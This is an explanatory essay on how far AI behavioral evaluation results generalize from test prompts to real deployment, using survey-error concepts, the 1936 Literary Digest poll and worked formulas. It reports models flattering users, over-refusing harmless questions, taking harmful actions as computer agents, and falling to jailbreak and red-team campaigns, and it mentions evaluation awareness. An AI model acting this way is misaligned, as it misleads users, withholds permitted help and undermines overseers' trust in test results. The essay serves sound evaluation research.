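# Which Prompts Do Behavioral Evaluation Results Generalize To?

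## What does it mean for an evaluation result to generalize?

A behavioral evaluation tests what an AI model does rather than what it knows. An evaluator sends the model inputs and counts how often it lies, flatters, refuses, or helps with something harmful. AI companies publish these counts when they release a model. The counts cover only the model's responses to the test inputs, but readers usually take them as facts about how the model treats its users. A result generalizes if it also approximately holds for inputs outside the test, and whether it does depends largely on which inputs those are.

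Survey researchers face a similar problem when they question a thousand people to draw conclusions about a country. Since the 1930s they have developed terms for the ways this inference can go wrong, and most of these terms also apply to evaluations of AI models, with prompts in place of people.

### From prompts to a percentage

A prompt is everything the model receives before it responds: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before the conversation. A prompt set is the collection of prompts an evaluation gives a model.

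Sycophancy is a convenient example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) widened the idea to "social sycophancy", or excessive concern for the user's self-image, and took some of its test material from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. One part of the test uses only posts where the forum judged the poster to be at fault, so a model that tells the poster they did nothing wrong contradicts a human verdict.

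For example, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) drew 1,000 of these posts at random and sent them all to every model, once through the chat interface and once through the programming interface. A judge, the person or model that decides whether a response shows the behavior, gave each response a 1 or a 0 on each of three forms of social sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses this test and calculates each rate by dividing the number of sycophantic responses by the number of scored ones. *ELEPHANT* reported that models sided with the poster against the forum in 42% of cases on average, with individual models between 18% and 65%.

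That 42% is a share of Reddit posts by people whom strangers had already judged to be at fault. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses production traffic, the conversations that a released model has with its users. The company sampled a million Claude conversations, kept about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on their own life, and used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these advice conversations.

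The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 42% and 9% to the prompts. But each figure is a behavior rate, meaning the share of units (turns, conversations or tasks) in a stated population on which the model shows the behavior. That rate can change with the population even if the model stays the same, so neither figure is a language model's single sycophancy rate.

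### The Literary Digest poll

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed straw ballots to about 10 million people and got nearly 2.4 million back. The final count, which History Matters reproduces, was 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt had 42.9% of the two-party vote in the poll but won 62.5% in the election. A simple random sample as large as the poll's would have had a margin of error of roughly 0.06 percentage points.

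The sociologist Matthew Salganik uses the poll to distinguish four groups of people in *3.3.1 Representation*, a section of his social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. The target population is the group a researcher wants to describe, here the voters of 1936. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher picks, here the 10 million names, most of them from telephone directories and car registers. The sample is the people the researcher picks from that list, here all of them, since the magazine wrote to everyone on it. The respondents are the people in the sample who answer.

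Lusinchi and the political scientist Peverill Squire both conclude that the mailing list alone did not make the *Digest* poll pick the wrong winner, although most retellings blame the list on the grounds that telephone and car owners were well-off and the well-off preferred Landon. In *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) used a Gallup survey from May 1937 that had asked people how they voted and whether they had returned a *Digest* ballot. By his estimate, 56.6% of the people on the mailing list favored Roosevelt, so the poll would have picked the right winner if everyone had replied. Of the 19.6 points of error, he attributes 5.9 to the list and 13.7 to the difference between those who replied and those who did not. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. The exact split is uncertain, because Lusinchi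 had to reweight a survey that was not a random sample, and an earlier rough calculation by Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse.

### Survey errors in a prompt set

Survey methodologists group such failures under the name total survey error. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the standard version, by Robert Groves and colleagues, which distinguishes errors of representation, concerning which units end up in the data, from errors of measurement, concerning the value the researcher records for each unit. In a prompt set, each unit is a prompt, and its value is the judge's score for the model's response.

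| Survey term | The 1936 poll | A sycophancy test on Reddit posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target population | Voters in the election | All the inputs that the claim covers, say every request for personal advice, each counted as often as the claim requires |
| Sampling frame | About 10 million names | *ELEPHANT*'s 2,000 posts whose authors the forum found at fault |
| Sample | The entire list | 1,000 posts drawn at random |
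| Respondents | Nearly 2.4 million people | Posts for which the judge could score a response |
| Recorded value | Choice of candidate | 1 or 0 |

Coverage error arises when part of the target population is missing from the frame. If the claim concerns all requests for personal advice, a frame of Reddit quarrels leaves out questions about medication doses, as well as quarrels described in two lines instead of a page. A frame can also include items outside the target population. *Chapter 5 Total Survey Error framework* gives the example of an outdated staff list that still contains former employees, and a prompt set can likewise contain requests that no user makes. Groves and colleagues, quoted by Sen and colleagues, write that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn", so running all 2,000 posts from the same frame instead of 1,000 would not reduce it.

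Running a second thousand prompts would reduce sampling error, the error from running only some of the prompts in the frame. A published margin of error usually describes only this error. For 1,000 random prompts and a rate near 42%, the margin is about three points either way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to make evaluators state which questions such a margin covers. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a technical publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates benchmark accuracy (the score on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (the score across a wider set of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included, and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark do not differ clearly across the wider set. Even generalized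 accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, and whether users ask such questions is a matter of coverage.

Evaluation prompts are also rarely drawn at random. Selection bias arises when a prompt's chance of inclusion depends on how the model behaves on it. Anthropic deliberately selected prompts this way when it tested its newer models on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Such prompts make a hard test that is useful for checking whether a known fault has shrunk, but the rate of sycophancy on them is not an estimate of the rate across all guidance conversations.

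Nonresponse has a less obvious counterpart, since a model nearly always returns something. It appears when a response drops out before scoring because it is empty, garbled or a refusal. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran four models on 36 safety prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses of 144. That can move a rate by about two points at most. A model that refuses a third of the prompts is another matter. The mathematical appendix of Bit by Bit gives the size of the bias when a researcher ignores nonresponse in a simple random sample:

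bias = cor(φ, y) × S(y) × S(φ) / φ̄

Here y is the outcome, φ is a unit's chance of yielding an answer, S is a standard deviation and φ̄ is the average of φ. If the correlation between y and φ is zero, missing answers only reduce precision. If the model refuses mainly on prompts where it would otherwise have misbehaved, the correlation is negative and the remaining responses make the model look better behaved than it is.

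Measurement error is a wrong score for a prompt that belongs in the set. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies from the same Reddit forum to be more receptive to the poster without changing their conclusions, and measured sycophancy went up. A judge that scores courtesy as flattery will get the rate wrong on any prompt set, however representative. Judges also disagree. In Messing's safety data, the choice among three judge models and its interactions with the prompts and the judging instructions accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Messing calls his framework "total evaluation error", after the survey version, but it covers only how much a result changes with such choices. Outside evidence, such as human labels, is needed to determine which judge is right.

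### The rate as an average over prompts

All of this can be written compactly. Let h(x) be the probability that the model's response to prompt x shows the behavior. (It is a probability because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs.) Let Q be the test distribution, which gives each prompt its share of the test, and P the deployment distribution, which gives each prompt its share of actual use. Then:

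rate under Q = Σ Q(x) h(x)

rate under P = Σ P(x) h(x)

The model enters both sums through the same h. Only the shares differ.

Anthropic's figures show how much the share of each kind of prompt can affect the overall rate. Relationship questions made up 12% of the guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%, so they contributed 3 percentage points of the 9% overall rate. Without them, the rate would have been about 6.8%. If relationship questions rose to half of the guidance conversations, the overall rate would rise to about 16% with no change in the model.

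Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P. Suppose a model always misbehaves on one group of prompts and never on any others, and that this group makes up one prompt in 10,000 under Q but nine in ten under P. An evaluator who draws 520 prompts from Q, as many as there are in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, will see no failures about 95% of the time, even though the failure rate in deployment is 90%. No real product looks like this, but the example shows that any limit on the rate under P has to come from something besides the test.

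Generalizing from Q to P requires a linking assumption, a premise about how the two relate. The simplest is that they are the same, which holds when the evaluator draws test prompts at random from the traffic the claim is about. A weaker premise is that no prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The rate under P is then at most c times the rate under Q, because each prompt's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of c. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% under Q, so with c = 10 the limit under P is 5.7%. If users send a kind of prompt that the test lacks, no finite c exists and the bound fails. Another premise is that each kind of prompt has the same behavior rate in the test as in deployment. Weighting, which counts some prompts more than others so that the test set's mix matches the target population, depends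 on this premise. All of these premises assume that h is the same function in the test and in deployment, which may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

These premises need defending case by case. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat log. The test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries on a standard measure of word overlap. But the log holds mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers type.

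### What a gap in coverage costs

When the frame misses part of the target population, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let u be the uncovered share of the population. Call the behavior rate on covered prompts r₁ and the rate on uncovered prompts r₂. The true rate is the average of the two, each counted by its share:

true rate = (1 − u) r₁ + u r₂

A test that represents the covered part perfectly still estimates only r₁. Subtract the true rate from r₁ and what remains is the coverage bias:

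coverage bias = u (r₁ − r₂)

The test result differs from the true rate by the uncovered share of prompts times the difference between the covered and uncovered rates. Suppose the set of prompts a test draws from leaves out 30% of what users send, and the model misbehaves on 1% of covered prompts and 5% of uncovered ones. The test yields 1%, but the true rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, more than twice as high.

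The bias is large only if the list misses a large share of people and those people differ substantially from the people on it. The *Digest*'s 10 million names left out at least 78% of the 45.6 million people who voted. Yet Lusinchi estimates that this biased the result by only 5.9 points, because the two groups voted fairly similarly. Roosevelt won about 57% of voters on the list and 64% of those off it, assuming everyone on the list voted.

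For a prompt set, r₂ is harder to estimate than u. An evaluator can often roughly estimate u from usage statistics, but nobody has run the model on the missing prompts. If r₂ could be anything from 0 to 100%, a test result of 1% with 30% uncovered is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.7% and 30.7%. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs either results on prompts from the uncovered part or an argument that the model behaves much the same there.

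### Four kinds of claim

How much these errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to say. Four kinds of claim come up again and again:

- An existence claim states that a behavior can occur, and a single response that others can reproduce is enough, however odd the prompt.
- A comparison claim states that one model shows the behavior less than another, and it needs a prompt set on which the models rank as they would in the target population, even if both rates are off.
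- A rate claim states how often the behavior occurs, and it needs every kind of prompt in its right proportion, because too much of any one kind shifts the average.
- A bound claim states that the behavior occurs at most so often, and it needs enough prompts for an absence of failures to be informative, with no gap in coverage where failures could be common.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task, which gave them good grounds to claim that the behavior exists. Rankings of models do not always generalize to new prompts, although they seem safer than rates because the models face the same prompts. *ELEPHANT* found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of the models it tested, contrary to the pattern in earlier work. Both the prompts and the definition of sycophancy had changed, so either could explain the difference.

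Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another. For a bound, 299 prompts are enough to give a model that fails 1% of the time less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. However, gaps in coverage can make a bound wrong while leaving a comparison correct. With enough prompts, the test correctly ranks the model that fails on 1% of covered prompts and 5% of uncovered ones above a rival that fails twice as often on both. But a developer who saw the 1% and promised "at most 2%" would be wrong.

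## Which population of prompts should a claim be about?

If a developer promises that a model misbehaves "at most 2% of the time in deployment", the 2% could be the share of responses, the share of conversations, or the share of users who encounter misbehavior in a given month. "Deployment" could mean the company's own chat app or every product that other firms build on the model, this week or next year, with or without users who try to make the model misbehave. Each reading defines a different target population, and the promise can be true under one reading and false under another.

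### Responses, conversations and users

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 counts harmful results by prompt rather than by response. As Kaur recounts, Anthropic ran the model on 328 prompts, and four of them produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate of harmful ones can't be calculated from this count, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

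If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses is between 4 and 20, and the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the model's responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. This narrows the range slightly, but the counts for the other three prompts are unknown.

It is also unclear which population the prompts represent. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), described its internal test set only as a "large representative set of harmful prompts." Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the 328 prompts included some common internet jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The rate on such a set depends on how many jailbreaks the company included.

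Larger units usually give larger rates. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the company's chat products ran to 13 rounds. The median session that did so in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of turns, independently of what happened before. Then 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, of the 13-round conversations contain a failure, compared with 1% of the single-prompt sessions. If failures tend to occur together in the same conversations, the 12% falls, and in the extreme case it falls to 1%. An evaluator who tests only single turns can't tell where in that range the model lies. (A single prompt to an agent can also set off hours of work, so turns are a poor unit there.)

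Counting by user also changes the weights. Suppose a tenth of users send half of all messages, and the model is sycophantic on 3% of their messages but on 1% of everyone else's. The rate per message is 2%, but the average rate per user is 1.2%, because the heavy users make up half of the messages but only a tenth of the users.

Social media companies have had to make a similar choice. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define the prevalence of violating content as a share of views:

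prevalence = Σ C(j) Y(j) / Σ C(j)

C(j) is the number of views that item j received on a given day, and Y(j) is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The measure uses views because an item posted once may reach many people or nobody. If 10 of 1,000 items break the policy, they make up 1% of items. If each of those 10 gets 1,000 views and each of the others gets 100, the 10 account for 9.2% of views. If each of the 10 gets only one view and the others still get 100, the 10 account for 0.01%.

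For a chatbot, an item is a distinct prompt and a view is one instance of someone sending it. Removing duplicates from a log of prompts therefore means counting items instead of views. That is sensible for finding many different failures, but it is a mistake when the claim is about what users experience. User complaints are also a poor substitute for counting views, since prevalence at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

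### The product around the model

The same question can reach the same model through several products, which differ in their system prompts and in what their users ask for. In the study that sent 1,000 Reddit posts through both a chat interface and a programming interface, social sycophancy differed between the two. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, which summarizes the company's test results, lists a separate even-handedness score of 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on claude.ai. The system prompt there includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, which businesses that build on the model don't have to include.

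Products also differ in the tasks people bring to them and in how much people delegate. An earlier Economic Index report by Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the programming interface (API) as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The June 2026 report rates how much the model decides on its own from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than the chat products. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of that difference to people delegating more on the same kinds of task. So a test set could match Claude Code's topics and still misrepresent its use if its instructions leave less for the model to decide than users' instructions do.

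Differences between companies can be larger still. Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). Gizmodo reported that programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT. The companies classify use differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a model failed on a tenth of coding requests and on nothing else, its overall failure rate would be 3.5% with Claude's mix of uses and 0.42% with ChatGPT's.

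Usage studies also have coverage gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026) draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Anthropic acknowledges in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. An evaluator who matches a test to either company's chat data can make a claim about chat, but chat is a shrinking part of what these models do.

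### How quickly the mix changes

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that non-work messages rose from about half of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to about 73% in July 2025. The number of work messages still more than tripled over that period, while non-work messages grew about eightfold. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use, while writing declined from 36%.

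New features also change the mix of prompts. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) reports that the share of messages about making, analyzing or finding multimedia rose to 7.8% after ChatGPT Images 2.0 was released in April 2026. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic in November 2025 to 19% three months later, which Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes as diversification. This matters for testing because a list of common tasks then covers a shrinking share of traffic.

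Some of the variation in what people ask depends on the time of day, the day of the week and the time of year. Personal use accounts for about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat products on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

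Suppose tax questions make up 1% of traffic in May and 8% at the tax deadline, and a model gives harmful advice on 10% of them and on 1% of everything else. Its overall rate of harmful advice is then 1.09% in May and 1.72% at the deadline. Anthropic's earlier Index reports each used a seven-day sample. The March report's sample ran from February 5 to 12, so it included little of the deadline increase in tax questions. Anthropic now samples continuously.

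A developer's claim at release is about traffic that doesn't exist yet, and the release may change what people ask. If the developer publishes the behavior rate for each kind of request, along with each kind's share of the requests behind the overall rate, readers can recompute the overall rate when those shares change. Pinterest does something like this when it breaks down a single daily sample by the viewer's country, the part of the app and the age of the content.

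### Ordinary use, misuse and attack

Kaur treats deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks, including attacks in other languages, in code, or disguised as role-play. A single misbehavior rate for the whole mixture mostly reflects ordinary use. Suppose one message in a thousand is an attack, attacks succeed a fifth of the time, and the model never misbehaves otherwise. The overall rate is then 0.02%, which is correct but doesn't help anyone who needs to know how often attacks succeed.

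Developers also trade errors on ordinary use against errors on misuse. Anthropic set a larger safety margin for the filters on Claude Fable 5 than for those on its other models, so they block more harmless requests in exchange for more assurance that harmful ones are blocked. Averaging the two error rates would hide this tradeoff, so each rate needs its own population of prompts.

An evaluator can in principle sample ordinary users' prompts from a log, because what those users ask depends only loosely on which model answers. Attackers look for prompts that work and try a new wording when a developer blocks the old one, so the distribution of their prompts depends on the model's behavior. A log of attacks on last year's model therefore mostly contains prompts that were worth trying against that model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and argues that building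 one should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks. Such a collection would help, but it would become outdated as models change.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 500 has a 99% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. A claim that the attack success rate is 1% is therefore incomplete unless it also states how many attempts or hours the attackers had, how skilled they were, and what access they had to the model.

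Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of such a claim. It describes a test of input and output filters that the company trained on synthetic prompts and responses to detect and block harmful content. Outsiders spent more than 3,000 estimated hours trying to break a prototype, and none reported getting answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The claim is informative because it specifies how much effort the outsiders made and what counted as success. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions, so it would have done badly if the claim had been about ordinary users' prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, a single method that works across all the forbidden questions.

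Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last response, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial means starting afresh with a different person or random seed. Suppose ten such campaigns of 100 prompts all fail. Treating them as 1,000 independent prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate per prompt. But a claim about attackers concerns the chance that a campaign succeeds, and treating the data as ten trials gives an upper limit of 26% on that chance.

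The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how good the attackers were. Suppose a team's method would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails on a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If the method would still break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try the method on a model they know to be unsafe, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

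### Counting failures or weighing them

A behavior rate counts every failure equally. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a US government draft on benchmark testing, objects to this. An AI agent that returns a result in the wrong format and one that deletes a company's production database have each failed once. The comment argues that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

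One remedy multiplies each prompt's contribution by a severity score s(x), the average harm of a failure on that prompt:

severity-weighted rate = Σ P(x) h(x) s(x)

Suppose model A fails in 2% of conversations with a severity of 1, and model B fails in 0.1% of them with a severity of 100. Multiplying rate by severity gives A a score of 0.02 and B a score of 0.1, so B is five times worse, although it fails a twentieth as often. But if B's failures are rated 10, B scores 0.01 and is better. B is worse only if the severity of its failures is above 20, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it is.

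The main argument for plain frequency is that people who disagree about values can still agree on a count. A count is also more stable than a severity-weighted score. Model B would fail about 10 times in 10,000 conversations, and a rerun could easily produce 5 or 15 failures, which would halve its severity-weighted score or raise it by half. Severity scores add little when all instances of a fault are about equally bad, as with refusals of harmless questions. But for agents with access to money or databases, a plain count seems hard to defend as the only figure.

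Reporting failures by severity grade avoids choosing a score. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, using six grades from none to critical. In one of its samples, Claude 4.5 Haiku was tested on 120 scenarios that another model had refined to draw out harmful actions, 60 involving the operating system and 60 involving several applications.

| Worst harm in the scenario | Operating system | Several applications |
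| --- | --- | --- |
| Any harm | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| Medium or worse | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| High or critical | 16.7% | 11.6% |

Harm of some kind was more common in scenarios with several applications, but serious harm was more common in operating system scenarios. With only 60 scenarios in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Even so, someone who saw only the first row would reach a different conclusion about where the danger is than someone who saw only the last.

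Severity can also determine how much evidence a decision requires, without changing how the rate is counted. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If "unsafe" means a 1% harm rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, the regulator should ask for at least 915 prompts without a failure. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the number rises to 9,204.

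### When a lead on the test reverses

All of these choices also affect comparisons between models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula for a test that keeps some units of the target population and excludes the rest:

target difference = (1 − W) × kept difference + W × excluded difference

W is the share of the population that the test excludes. The kept difference is one model's lead over another on the prompts the test covers, and the excluded difference is that model's lead on the prompts the test leaves out. The formula holds for any score that is an average over prompts, including behavior rates. It is the earlier calculation of coverage bias, applied to a difference between two models instead of to one model's rate.

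Setting the target difference to zero gives Li's break-even value, the amount by which the lead must shrink between the covered and the excluded part before the overall ranking changes:

break-even = |kept difference| / W

Suppose a test covers 40% of the prompts users send, so the uncovered share, W, is 0.6. Model A is sycophantic on 5% of the covered prompts and model B on 7%, so A leads by 2 points. The models break even overall if A's lead is 2 / 0.6, or 3.33 points, smaller on the uncovered prompts, which would put A's sycophancy rate there 1.33 points above B's. If the gap is any larger, B is the less sycophantic model overall. The evaluator can calculate this threshold without running either model on the uncovered prompts, then judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

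Without any judgment of that kind, we can conclude little from a 2-point lead. In the worst case, A always misbehaves on the excluded prompts and B never does, a difference of −100 points. A is then certain to lead across the whole population only if 2(1 − W) is greater than 100W, so the test must exclude less than 2% of the population. Reweighting the covered prompts doesn't remove the problem, because if a rule excludes a kind of prompt altogether, the test has no prompts of that kind to reweight.

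Li audited ten benchmarks for recommendation, search and predicting missing links in databases. Seven of them excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they evaluate. For one benchmark, WN18RR, Li could recover the excluded part, which consisted of word meanings from the dictionary database WordNet, and compare models on the whole. One of 15 pairs of models clearly changed places. On the kept part, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on a measure of how often a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Their order would reverse overall if the gap shifted toward ConvE by more than 0.0090 between the kept part and the excluded part. It shifted by 0.0253, and ConvE led overall by 0.0104.

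The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded meanings to resemble the kept ones in number of links, and it did not occur on a second common measure, where DistMult stayed ahead. These benchmarks have little in common with tests of sycophancy or refusals, so one in 15 is not an estimate of how often chatbot rankings would reverse. The result does show that rankings can reverse in practice, and that whether they do can depend on how the evaluator defines the population.

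### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to state

NIST AI 800-2, the draft that the Princeton researchers were commenting on, starts with the purpose of an evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced the draft in January as voluntary guidance in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July, still linked to the draft.

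Under Practice 1.1 of the draft, evaluators first set clear objectives, and under Practice 1.2 they choose benchmarks to match. The Princeton comment quotes Practice 1.1 as saying that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", so an evaluator should decide in advance whether an average is the right quantity. Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to qualify their claims about the results. The draft is mainly about capabilities, but NIST writes that many of its practices also apply to other properties of models.

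A clear objective for measuring a behavior rate might be: "We want to know the share of conversations on our consumer chat app in the first quarter of 2027, leaving out deliberate attacks, in which the model tells a user something false to please them." An evaluator can see from this that a set of single-turn Reddit posts doesn't match the objective. Researchers at Princeton University would also specify whether a person checks the model's work before anyone acts on it. They argue that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone.

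## What do hand-written, templated and model-written prompts cover?

An evaluator who has defined a target population would ideally draw prompts from it at random. Most instead write the prompts themselves, work through a list of topics, or have a language model write them. The sampling frame is then what the evaluator thought of, what the list contained, or what the model tends to produce.

### How test designers choose their items

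*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most combined items from several sources. Designers wrote at least some items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, and had a language model generate some in 31.2%. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 7.0% relied on random selection alone. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get.

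Data chosen because it is easy to get can distort a test in ways its designer doesn't notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest. It bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers people can handle on paper. A benchmark of AIME questions therefore can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, on which language models perform worse. Only 8.1% of the reviewed benchmarks concern alignment, so these figures describe benchmarking in general rather than behavioral evaluation in particular.

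A more recent and much larger mapping, *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), covers 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduce or update a test. The share with model-generated material rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has stayed near half since. About 95% of the 2026 papers use a fixed collection of items or tasks, and about 82% appear to use only English. A language model assigned these labels, and Wang didn't measure their accuracy. The mapping also puts hand-written items and recorded real-world material in one category, so it can't show how many tests use actual user requests.

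In a quarter of the 2026 papers, models both generated material and scored responses. Wang worries that more such tests may not add independent evidence, because the models can miss the same things. If a generator rarely produces prompts that invite a subtle kind of manipulation, a judge from the same model family may also overlook that manipulation. The labels don't show how often the same model did both jobs.

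### Hand-written prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Anecdotes about models such as Meta's Llama 2 suggested that alarming words caused these refusals, so the paper lists ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. One is a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others include questions about violence in video games, the definitions of crimes, and private details of fictional characters.

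Each of the ten types has 25 safe prompts, written by hand with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. Every prompt is a one-sentence question in English. Changing the safe prompts as little as possible produced 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts reveal models that pass the safe part by complying with everything.

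The prompt writers worked from a list of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, and wrote what they could think of for each. Their prompts cover refusals set off by a suspicious word or topic in a short question, but not a nurse's page-long question about overdoses, a refusal in the tenth turn of a conversation, or anything in another language.

The list also determines how much each type counts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, but most of those refusals came from one type, questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. It refused 52% of these and 1.3% of everything else. Fictional privacy makes up a tenth of the set only because Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 prompts of every type. If it made up a hundredth, GPT-4's overall refusal rate would be 1.8%. They describe the set as diagnostic and publish the rates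 by type, which are much more useful than the total.

### Prompts derived from a list of risks

A templated set covers every combination in a grid, rather than whichever prompts its author chooses to write. The designer lists the topics and decides on a few versions of each prompt. In older sets, each prompt was often a stock sentence with a gap for the topic. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, has models write the sentences, but a grid still determines what the test contains. It combines 335 risks with two versions of a request and four languages, which gives 2,680 prompts.

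The list of risks comes from regulation. A program searches 16 sources of AI law and policy, including Congress.gov and the EU AI Office, and a language model extracts individual clauses. A keyword filter keeps clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as weapons or fraud, and discards administrative ones. Another model and a human reviewer check the remaining clauses, and a classifier then assigns each one to an existing risk or proposes a new one. The current version adds 21 risks to the 314 in the 2024 edition, including autonomous cyberattacks and theft of model weights. These additions came from 31 clauses, of which 17 were from the United States and six from China.

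For each risk, a model then writes eight candidate requests, each in the style of a randomly chosen persona. A larger model criticizes the requests, and the first model rewrites them. Either a person then picks the best five or the program keeps the first five. A second version of each request opens with an appeal to authority. Another model translates both versions into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

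This procedure gives good reason to believe that the test covers what regulators worry about. It misses harms that no regulator has written down and harms that a law addresses only through procedural requirements. Users don't request sycophancy, for instance, so it has no obvious place in a list of forbidden requests. The generator's instructions also ask for a clear harmful intention, which makes refusal the right answer but excludes people who hide their purpose.

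Two of the results suggest that the prompts differ from ordinary requests on the same subjects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters in front of the models blocked every prompt, including those in the category "Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries". These filters are very unlikely to block everyone who asks for legal or medical advice, so either the prompts are unusually blatant or something else about the test triggered them, such as one account sending thousands of attacks.

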